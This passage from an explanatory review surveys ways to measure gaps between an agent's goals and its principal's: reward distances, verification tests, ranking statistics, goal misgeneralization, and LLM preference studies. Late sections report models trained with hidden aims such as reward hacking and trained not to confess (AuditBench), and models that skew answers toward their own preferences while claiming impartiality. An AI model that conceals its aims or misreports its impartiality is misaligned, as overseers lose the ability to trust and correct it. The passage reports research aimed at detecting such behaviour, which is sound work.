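However, STARC's distance applies only to the environment for which the analyst calculated it. If roadworks changed the chance of reaching each door, the two robots that STARC treated as equivalent would value the shortcut differently. EPIC is designed to allow for such changes. Gleave and colleagues describe two reward functions that lead to the same path beside a cliff when every step goes as planned, but to different paths when the ground is slippery. The EPIC distance between these two functions is 0.27. Skalse and colleagues reply that an analyst can recalculate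 STARC for the new environment. That works only for changes the analyst foresees, and an analyst looking for hidden divergence is often worried about unforeseen ones.

### How the distances compare in tests

Skalse and colleagues generated small random environments and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. For each distance measure, they calculated how strongly the distance between two functions correlated with the loss from following the best policy for the wrong one. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC. Changing how STARC measured size and distance raised its correlation to 0.873. A similar change to EPIC reduced its correlation to 0.052, so the details of the formula can matter more than the choice between methods.

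In larger environments, analysts have to estimate these distances from samples, as Skalse and colleagues did with a simulated robot arm. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the real distance is zero. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71, and the other reward functions fell between the two in the expected order. The estimates were therefore good enough for ranking, but an auditor who read 0.90 as the actual distance would wrongly conclude that an agent with exactly the principal's goals had different ones.

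Rewards are also harder to compare when records are sparse. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 by 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable moves. An agent that can only step to a neighbouring square will make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC and DARD both become inaccurate when most of the moves they need are missing from the data, and calculating the values that STARC needs can take almost as much work as training an agent. The paper proposes a variant of EPIC for sparse data, which was better at recognising which inferred rewards came from the same agent. An auditor with a limited log would need to do something similar.

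All these measures require both reward functions. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for cases where the true reward is available, but a human principal's true reward is seldom available.

### A test instead of a distance

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown et al.) proposes a short set of test questions in place of a distance measure. An agent should pass only if it would act acceptably by the human's standards. The form of the test depends on what the human and the agent can each report. If the agent can state its reward weights, one question is enough. If it can only score situations, the tester needs at most one question per feature to work out the weights. If it can only choose between two courses of action, each answer rules out some possible weights.

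To build a test from such choices, the tester compares the human's best option with each alternative and drops any comparison whose answer follows from the others. The delivery principal would start with B against A, B against C and B against D. If no robot has a negative weight, the last is enough. A robot picks B over D only if

2 × distance weight > 4 × time weight + battery weight,

and any robot that meets this condition also prefers B to A and C. Robots 1 and 2 both fail. The robot that cares only about distance from people passes, although it is as far from the principal as Robot 2 by EPIC's measure.

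Brown and colleagues describe an agent that must cross an island without falling into the water. Two questions are enough to determine whether any agent is aligned there. The tester asks whether it would rather reach its destination than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water. They also prove that two specially constructed environments are enough to check alignment in every environment with the same situations and the same human reward, provided the tester can see everything the agent would do in those two.

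The test is weaker if the tester can only watch an agent act. An agent that took the right action once may take a different one in the same situation next time, so no number of observations gives certainty. Even the stronger versions of the test assume that the agent's answers come from the goals it acts on. A model trained to conceal its behaviour, like those in *AuditBench*, could answer every question correctly and still act on different goals.

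A pass also covers only the options the tester considered. Suppose a very slow fifth route opens, with scores (0, 0, 3.5). The principal still prefers B, by 11 to 10.5, but the robot that passed the test would take the new route.

### Comparing rankings

A principal who can't supply a reward function can usually rank some outcomes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare such a ranking with the one a reward function implies, using a statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

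(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that both parties rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that only the first party considers equal, and Y is the number that only the second does. The result runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The principal and Robot 2 agree about five of the six pairs among the four routes and disagree about B and D, so Robot 2 scores (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Robot 1 agrees with the principal about only two pairs and scores −0.33. If the principal considered B and D equally good, Robot 2's score would rise to 5 / √(5 × 6), or 0.91.

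Scale and zero point don't affect a ranking, and neither does shaping if all the courses of action begin in the same place. But a ranking of sure outcomes ignores the size of the gaps between them, so Robot 2 scores a perfect 1 on routes A, B and C. Muslimani and colleagues also let people rank gambles, which recovers some of this information. In their example, someone might rank a car that usually drives safely but crashes 10 per cent of the time above or below one that never leaves its parking space. In the delivery example, adding a gamble with a 55 per cent chance of B and a 45 per cent chance of A lowers Robot 2's score from 1 to 0.67, because the principal prefers a sure C to that gamble and Robot 2 doesn't.

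Muslimani and colleagues gave the statistic to 11 people who work with reinforcement learning and asked them to choose between reward functions. It raised their success rate in choosing ones that trained good agents by 41 per cent. But the statistic needs a fair number of comparisons. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) applied it to a racing game, with an AI model as the judge. It predicted the judge's later preferences comfortably better than chance only after about 100 comparisons.

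### Exaggerated profiles

Ratings on a common scale keep the sizes of the gaps. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, asked 75 language models and 376 people in the United States to rate qualities of an ideal AI system from 0 to 10. The qualities fell under six themes, including ethics, performance and agency, which here means roughly self-direction. The researchers subtracted each party's average, so that generous raters would not look different from strict ones, and then calculated

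correlation × 1 / (1 + typical gap).

The correlation captures the shape of a profile, and the typical gap (the root mean square difference) captures how far apart the ratings are.

The quarter of models with the lowest scores still had an average correlation of 0.93 with the human profile. They scored low mostly because they exaggerated the differences between themes. On average, they rated agency 8.9 points below the other themes, while people rated it 3.5 points below. Capable models could also score low. GPT-5 scored 0.296, while the much less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, scored highest at 0.575.

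The high correlations are less impressive than they look because, as with route D, a single item can determine the result. Here they come almost entirely from agency, which people and the models both rated lowest. The correlation between people's average ratings and the averages of all 75 models is 0.98 over the six themes, but only about 0.04 when agency is left out. People rated adaptability highest, while the models rated ethics highest.

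About three-quarters of the models also matched the average human profile better than the median person did. Lau and colleagues attribute this to the models' stereotyped answers, which resemble an average more than most individuals' answers do. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model agrees with one particular principal. The study also measured only the models' stated priorities for an AI system, not how the models behave.

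### Comparing how values relate to each other

*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) compares the relationships among values instead of their ranks. It uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten values in a circle. People who care a lot about one value, such as tradition, tend to care about its neighbours, such as conformity, and less about the values on the opposite side.

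Researchers told seven language models to answer questionnaires as people who greatly valued one of ten values, such as power or tradition. They calculated the correlation between every pair of values across the answers and drew the results as a map, with related values close together. They then moved, rotated and resized the map to fit one made from human data, and scored how closely the two maps matched. With the mixture of prompts that worked best overall, similarity ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

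This measure would be a poor detector of divergence by itself, because someone who lives for power and someone who lives for helping others can agree that the two conflict, and their maps could be identical. It may be more useful for checking whether an agent uses words as people do. If "tradition" sat beside "stimulation" on an agent's map, the agent would probably mean something different by one of them.

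### Comparing trees

An edit distance between two goal trees counts the changes needed to turn one into the other, such as adding a goal, deleting one or changing its label. It is easy to calculate and explain, but it can be above zero for two trees that express the same goals in different ways.

Suppose one tree has "deliver the parcel" at the top, with "take the north road" and "take the south road" below it. Routes A and B are under the north road, and route C is under the south road. Another tree lists A, B and C directly under "deliver the parcel". Both trees allow the same three routes, but their edit distance is 2 because turning the first into the second means deleting both roads. Suppose two other trees are identical except that one has "nobody gets hurt" at the top and the other has "nobody sues". Their edit distance is only 1, although their top goals differ and could lead to very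 different conduct after an accident with no witnesses.

Splitting a goal into parts changes the weights people give goals and increases the distance between the two sets. A count of goals and links also doesn't capture differences in priorities, such as whether someone prefers free coffee or better coffee from a shop.

Analysts could reduce these problems by first putting both trees into a standard form, as they do for reward functions. They could remove steps that involve no real choice, merge goals that mean the same thing, and give more weight to changes near the top. Each of these requires judging what the goals mean. It might be safer to compare the actions each tree permits in a range of situations, although this brings back the problem of choosing the situations.

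### When the concepts don't match

Distances between reward functions have the advantage that the two parties only need to score the same situations, and don't need to share a list of features. An analyst could compare reward functions inferred from two language models by scoring the same texts with both functions, even though each function puts weights on a different model's internal numbers.

But the description of each situation has to include whatever either party cares about. Suppose a delivery log records only the average distance from people, and the principal cares about the closest approach. Two trips can have the same average even though one passed within half a metre of a child. Both trips then have the same entry in the log, so no distance between goals calculated from it can show that the principal and the robot disagree about them.

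Brown and colleagues argue that an imperfect match may be good enough, because a test needs only a weighted sum of features that approximates what the human wants. Their pilot with real people, who judged the driving from pictures, provides some evidence for this. But the resulting test was wrong often enough that mismatched concepts could still do considerable harm.

### Mistaken expectations of the agent

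An agent's goals can also differ from its principal's stated goals because of what the principal believes about the agent. In *Goal Alignment*, Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan describe a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The user wants good tea but does not think to say so, and the robot takes the nearest leaves, which are old and of poor quality.

Mechergui and Sreedharan represent a goal as a set of facts that should be true at the end. A stated goal is misaligned if the robot could make every fact in it true and still leave out something the user wanted. They say this can happen when the user and robot know different things about the task, differ in how well they can reason about it, or use different vocabularies.

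The method uses the user's mistaken beliefs about the robot as evidence of what the user wants. Suppose the user suggests that the robot fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves from the top of the cupboard and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow this plan. But if it knows what the user believes about it, it can work out the result the user expected, which is tea made with the good leaves and the ladder left beside the cupboard. Everything the user wants must be part of that result.

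The robot then has to separate the user's goals from side effects. A fact is more likely to be a goal if it explains why the plan is so long. A user who would accept any tea would not have sent the robot for a ladder, so the quality of the leaves probably matters. By the same reasoning, using the ladder also seems important, so the robot asks whether it can do without one. Mechergui and Sreedharan prefer specific questions like this to "Is that all you want?", because people leave out things they can't imagine being otherwise, such as making tea with water.

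In the tea example, the robot needed 4.2 questions on average. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried the method on 25 standard planning problems with simulated users. In 13 of them, the robot asked nothing because it could produce everything the user expected and didn't need to find out which parts mattered. That is good for the user, but an analyst comparing goals would learn little from it. On block-stacking problems, which had few facts to ask about, the robot asked about nearly every one.

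The method could prevent some false alarms. Suppose the delivery principal tells the robot to avoid the high street because they believe it brakes slowly. If the robot brakes well, it may use the high street safely, but a comparison with the stated goal would count this as a divergence. Asking whether the principal would mind the robot using the high street if nobody was at risk would show that they had misjudged the robot.

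To do this, the robot needs to know accurately what the user believes about it, and the robot and the user must share a vocabulary. If the robot had no concept of leaf quality, it would see only tea and a ladder in the result the user expected. It would ask whether the ladder mattered, be told that it didn't, and make the tea with the old leaves.

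## Do measured differences predict different conduct?

A measured gap between an agent's goals and its principal's is useful if it predicts something the agent has not done yet. Researchers can test this prediction by putting the agent in a new situation, or by planting a goal in an agent and seeing whether anyone can find it.

### The coin and the paddle

In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally still ran to the right-hand end.

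Counting coins would have hidden much of this failure, because an agent can bump into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Inverse reinforcement learning could not have revealed the problem in advance, because the agent's ordinary play was equally consistent with either goal. Splitting the reward into named parts would not have helped either. The coin was the only part, so a chart of the parts would have shown all the reward the agent expected at the end as coming from the coin.

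Examining the agent's internals would have worked better, up to a point. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic images from different stages of a level, some with a coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. An analyst who ran this check before anyone moved the coin would have known that something was wrong.

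But the analyst would probably have misjudged the agent's goal. The critic's estimates were highest just beside the end wall, which it had learned to value. The actor had learned to go right, so when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place its critic rated best.

Offering the agent a choice between the coin and the end of the level would have shown which it was pursuing, but somebody first has to think of moving the coin. The principal's stated goal can help, because a principal who says that only the coin matters has told the analyst what to move. Moving the coin also helps in training. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying its position within the last fifth of the level was enough for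 the agent to find it anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents are less prone to such failures if training favours levels where they fall furthest short of the best possible score.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler case. In the video game Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Agents learn to rely on the opponent's paddle, and they play worse if someone hides the opponent or changes how it moves.

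Blüml and colleagues tested agents on changes that should make games easier or leave them about as hard, such as stopping the traffic in a road-crossing game. More than 120 people each practised one of 15 games and then tried a changed version. Their average scores rose in 13 games and fell in two. IMPALA, one of the more robust agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

Saliency maps of the Pong agent would have been falsely reassuring, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. Moving the opponent's paddle in recorded images and checking whether the agent chose a different move would have shown that it relied on that paddle as a shortcut.

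It is less clear that comparing goals should have caught this failure. The Pong agent may have the goal its designers intended, winning points, but locate the ball using a cue that stops working. Blüml and colleagues call such agents misaligned, but a lower score doesn't by itself show a different goal. Their example from the game Kangaroo comes closer to showing one. The player is a mother kangaroo who should rescue her child, but agents prioritize fighting enemies. Separate estimates of the reward for rescuing and for fighting would probably have shown this before anyone changed the game.

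### Which object will the agent choose?

If an agent's choices in new situations follow a consistent ranking, measuring some of them should predict the rest. Brown and Young tested this on 108 agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained each agent to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of the agents again with a different object. Afterwards they put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs.

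Bradley–Terry scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. This is a strong result, because the agents had never had to choose between two goals in training, and some of the objects had colours or shapes that none of the agents had seen.

Brown and Young also predicted preferences from training history alone. Their model assigns a value to each colour and shape and simulates how training changes those values. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. Agents tended to keep goals from the first stage after the second, so a principal who knows only what an agent was last trained to do may not know all its goals.

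Some patterns did not carry over between studies. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually influenced choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem, which matched the original goal in colour but not shape, 89 per cent of the time.

### From preferences to work

In those mazes, the preference and the conduct both consisted of walking to an object. For a language model, answering questions about what it prefers is much less similar to most of the work people give it.

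Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five models choose between 72 donation recipients and, in separate conversations, advise a user where to donate. The rankings from the models' choices and from their advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less. But when correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for their favourites, one did slightly worse and two showed no significant difference. On longer agentic tasks, preferences made no detectable difference.

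*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a similar failure in writing. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. Three language models acted as judges and compared entries written for an outcome near the top of the writing model's ranking with entries written for one near the bottom. They preferred the entries for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could recognise better work, since 76.8 per cent of the time they preferred entries written after an instruction to try hard.

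The models' values did affect their writing when an entry would fund something harmful. Those entries beat entries with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time. A strong aversion can therefore affect a model's work even if its finer ranking of outcomes does not.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that models' preferences can affect their answers even when the user hasn't asked for those preferences. They asked models which leisure activities they preferred, and in a separate conversation asked them to pick at random between two activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred. In another test, models estimated the total number of spots on all living giraffes after the user mentioned that an estimate above or below some threshold would send money to a good cause. Most models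 shifted their estimates in the direction that would send the money, and Claude models often insisted that they were being impartial.

Together, these studies suggest that measured preferences predict advice and judgement calls fairly well but predict the quality of work poorly. In an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, however, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

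### Instructed priorities in three games

Abels and colleagues ran the fullest test of whether preferences measured in one setting predict conduct in another. They gave three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) written instructions describing 24 preference profiles. A profile might describe an agent that cares only about its own earnings, or one that cares equally about money and the environment. For 23 of the profiles, the researchers had a numerical target to compare with the preferences they later inferred.

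The models then played three games with a partner, and the instructions stated the partner's strategy. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and each player received 10 new tokens every round.

- In the public goods game, each token a player contributes costs that player more than it returns, but raises the players' total earnings.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall below a threshold.
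- In the common-pool game, both draw on a shared stock that regrows, but collapses if they take too much.

Choices in every game also had a stated effect on the environment. The researchers could therefore describe preferences in all three by the same formula, apart from a constant scale:

U = m · [(1 − a) · X + a · Y] − q · |X − Y| + e · E.

X is the model's own earnings, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental result. The weights *m*, *q* and *e* are for money, equality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. The number *a* is the fraction of *m* that applies to the partner's earnings. For example, a player might choose either 12 tokens for itself and 4 for its partner, or 8 each. A player that cares only about its own money takes the 12. One with *m* and *q* both at 0.5 and *a* at 0 values the unequal split at 6 − 4 = 2 and the equal split at 4, so it chooses the equal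 one.

A low contribution might reflect selfishness or a failure to think ahead, so Abels and colleagues estimated decision errors together with preferences. The probability of each of the 11 possible choices in a round is

(1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · P_far + ω · P_near] + ε / 11.

P_far comes from a softmax rule for a player who looks ahead to the end of the game, and P_near comes from the same rule for a player who looks only at the current round. ω is how often the player is short-sighted, and ε is how often it picks at random. Other terms account for discounting later rewards and a habit of repeating the last choice.

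Separately, the models took 15 tests of the kind economists use to measure preferences, such as dividing money between two people. Ten tests were established and five were new. The researchers fitted the same preference formula to the answers but modeled errors more simply.

The instructed and estimated weights correlated at 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the battery. The averages show where the estimates were wrong.

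| Instructed priority | Target | Estimate from games | Estimate from battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the concern for money | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share of the concern for money | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Weight on money | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Weight on money | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Weight on money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Weight on the environment | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The games clearly separated selfish profiles from generous ones, but gave almost the same average for weights of a third and a half. The delivery principal puts 60 per cent of the total weight on distance from people and Robot 2 puts 50 per cent. This difference is smaller than the one between a third and a half, so a method no more sensitive than the games could easily miss it.

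The estimated weights also depended on the game. Models instructed to care only about the environment had an average estimated weight of 0.98 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game. Taking less from a shared stock can also raise a player's own earnings, which may make concern for the environment hard to distinguish from self-interest.

A model may not adopt the priorities in its instructions, so a mismatch between those priorities and its estimated preferences is not necessarily an estimation error. Abels and colleagues tested this by predicting choices in scenarios they had left out of the fitting. Their predictions were better when the preferences could differ from the instructions than when they had to match them. This held even when they re-estimated the decision errors, so some of the mismatches were probably real.

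The models' answers to the battery predicted their play in the games poorly. When the models had no instructions about priorities, their answers implied that they cared about a partner's money as much as their own, and a good deal about the environment. But in all three games, nearly all their concern for money was for their own. Poor planning does not explain the gap, because even in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan, the preferences from the battery underestimated how much every model would take for itself in every game.

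A principal who relied on the battery might send out an agent that seemed generous but bargained selfishly. In a related finding, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* reports that giving models a persona made their self-descriptions more consistent between sessions but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

Play in one game was a better guide to play in another. Abels and colleagues estimated preferences and errors in one game and used them unchanged to predict choices in the others. They compared these predictions with a benchmark that used the instructed priorities and assumed almost perfect play. The transferred estimates usually predicted the correct action at least as often as the benchmark. They did slightly worse for Qwen in the common-pool game, and for Muse when its common-pool play was used to predict its public goods play. Estimates from the collective-risk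 game were the most informative.

This success is partly due to the decision errors, which the researchers transferred along with the preferences and which were almost entirely absent from the benchmark. The games are also similar, and each had one description and a partner whose strategy the model knew. No people played, so the study can show that an agent's inferred goals predict its conduct, but not that differences between an agent's goals and a person's predict different conduct.

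### Searching for planted aims

Auditors look for hidden aims in a model without first measuring all its goals. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim of reward hacking and challenged four teams to identify the aim. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench*. That paper extends the exercise to many more models and replaces the human teams with an AI investigator.

Its 56 models cover 14 behaviours. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on sample conversations that displayed it, and in others by training them on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses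 was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. This tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of as a chat. A similar tool that had the model under investigation write the user's side of the conversation reached 53.2 per cent, and one that supplied the first words of its answer reached 51.6 per cent. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, all three techniques did no better than conversation. Adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest reduced success to 22.3 per cent, partly because the model then claimed to have faults it didn't have.

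How a model acquired a behaviour affected the investigator's success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2 per cent of the time with models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. With this second group, most tools made the investigator less successful than it was with conversation alone.

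Tools for looking inside the network helped mainly with the easiest group, where they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. In one such model, which was secretly hostile to AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts by conversation and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. The investigator sometimes failed even with relevant evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, another tool picked out activity related to the tests' format, but the investigator still did not guess the behaviour.

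The success rates for finding planted aims are a poor estimate of how often an auditor would find an aim that arose by accident. Planted aims may be easier to find, because a short burst of training on one behaviour can leave unusually clear traces. They may also be harder to find, because the model may have been trained not to reveal them, which is rare for ordinary models.

These audits also fall far short of comparing two hierarchies. An investigator could correctly guess that the model favours Russia's interests without learning how much the model would sacrifice for them or what its principal would accept. The investigator also knew that there was something to find, and could get nine guesses out of ten wrong without penalty.

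### What a direct test would need

A direct test would measure an agent's goals and a principal's, predict where the two will want different things, and then check.

Researchers would need to know the true goals on both sides, and the reward used to train an agent may differ from the goal it learned. *IR³* (2026) trains language models with five known reward models and checks how well inverse reinforcement learning recovers each one. This is a fair test of recovering the reward, but if a model had learned a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did, a method that correctly identified that goal would appear to have failed. It would be safer to start with programs that calculate their choices from explicit weights, then move on to trained agents whose preferences researchers had mapped as thoroughly as Brown and Young did.

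Measured goals are harder to check for principals. Researchers could pay volunteers by a fixed formula in a game, so that everyone knew what the volunteers had reason to want. For people pursuing their own goals, the best available check is what they choose later. Their opinion of an agent is not a good enough check. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people wrote instructions for one AI agent and made choices for another to learn from. When they had to pick one of the two agents to decide for them, they did not pick the better match significantly more often than chance.

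Researchers should use the same method to extract goals from people and models. People could play Abels and colleagues' games under the same rules as the models. The researchers could estimate players' decision errors separately from their goals, so that a short-sighted person would not seem to have different goals from a model that plans further ahead.

The researchers should also finalize their predictions before anyone sees the new situations. The user studies of reward charts found that describing an agent well is not the same as predicting what it will do. Some pairs should have the same goals but different beliefs, like the principal and the robot with the faulty map. Others should have different goals but identical records so far, like the principal and Robot 2 before route D opened.

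Overall accuracy would be a misleading score. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs turn out to want different things in the new situation. A method that never gives a warning is right 80 times. One that gives 25 warnings, 15 of them correct, is right only five more times, although it catches three-quarters of the real divergences. Four in ten of its warnings are false. The score should account for how much the principal loses in each case, since equal distances between goals can lead to very different losses.

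The method should also outperform a simple baseline that ignores goals and predicts that parties who have often disagreed will disagree again. Pairs with identical records are the hardest cases for this baseline because their records give it no basis for a prediction.
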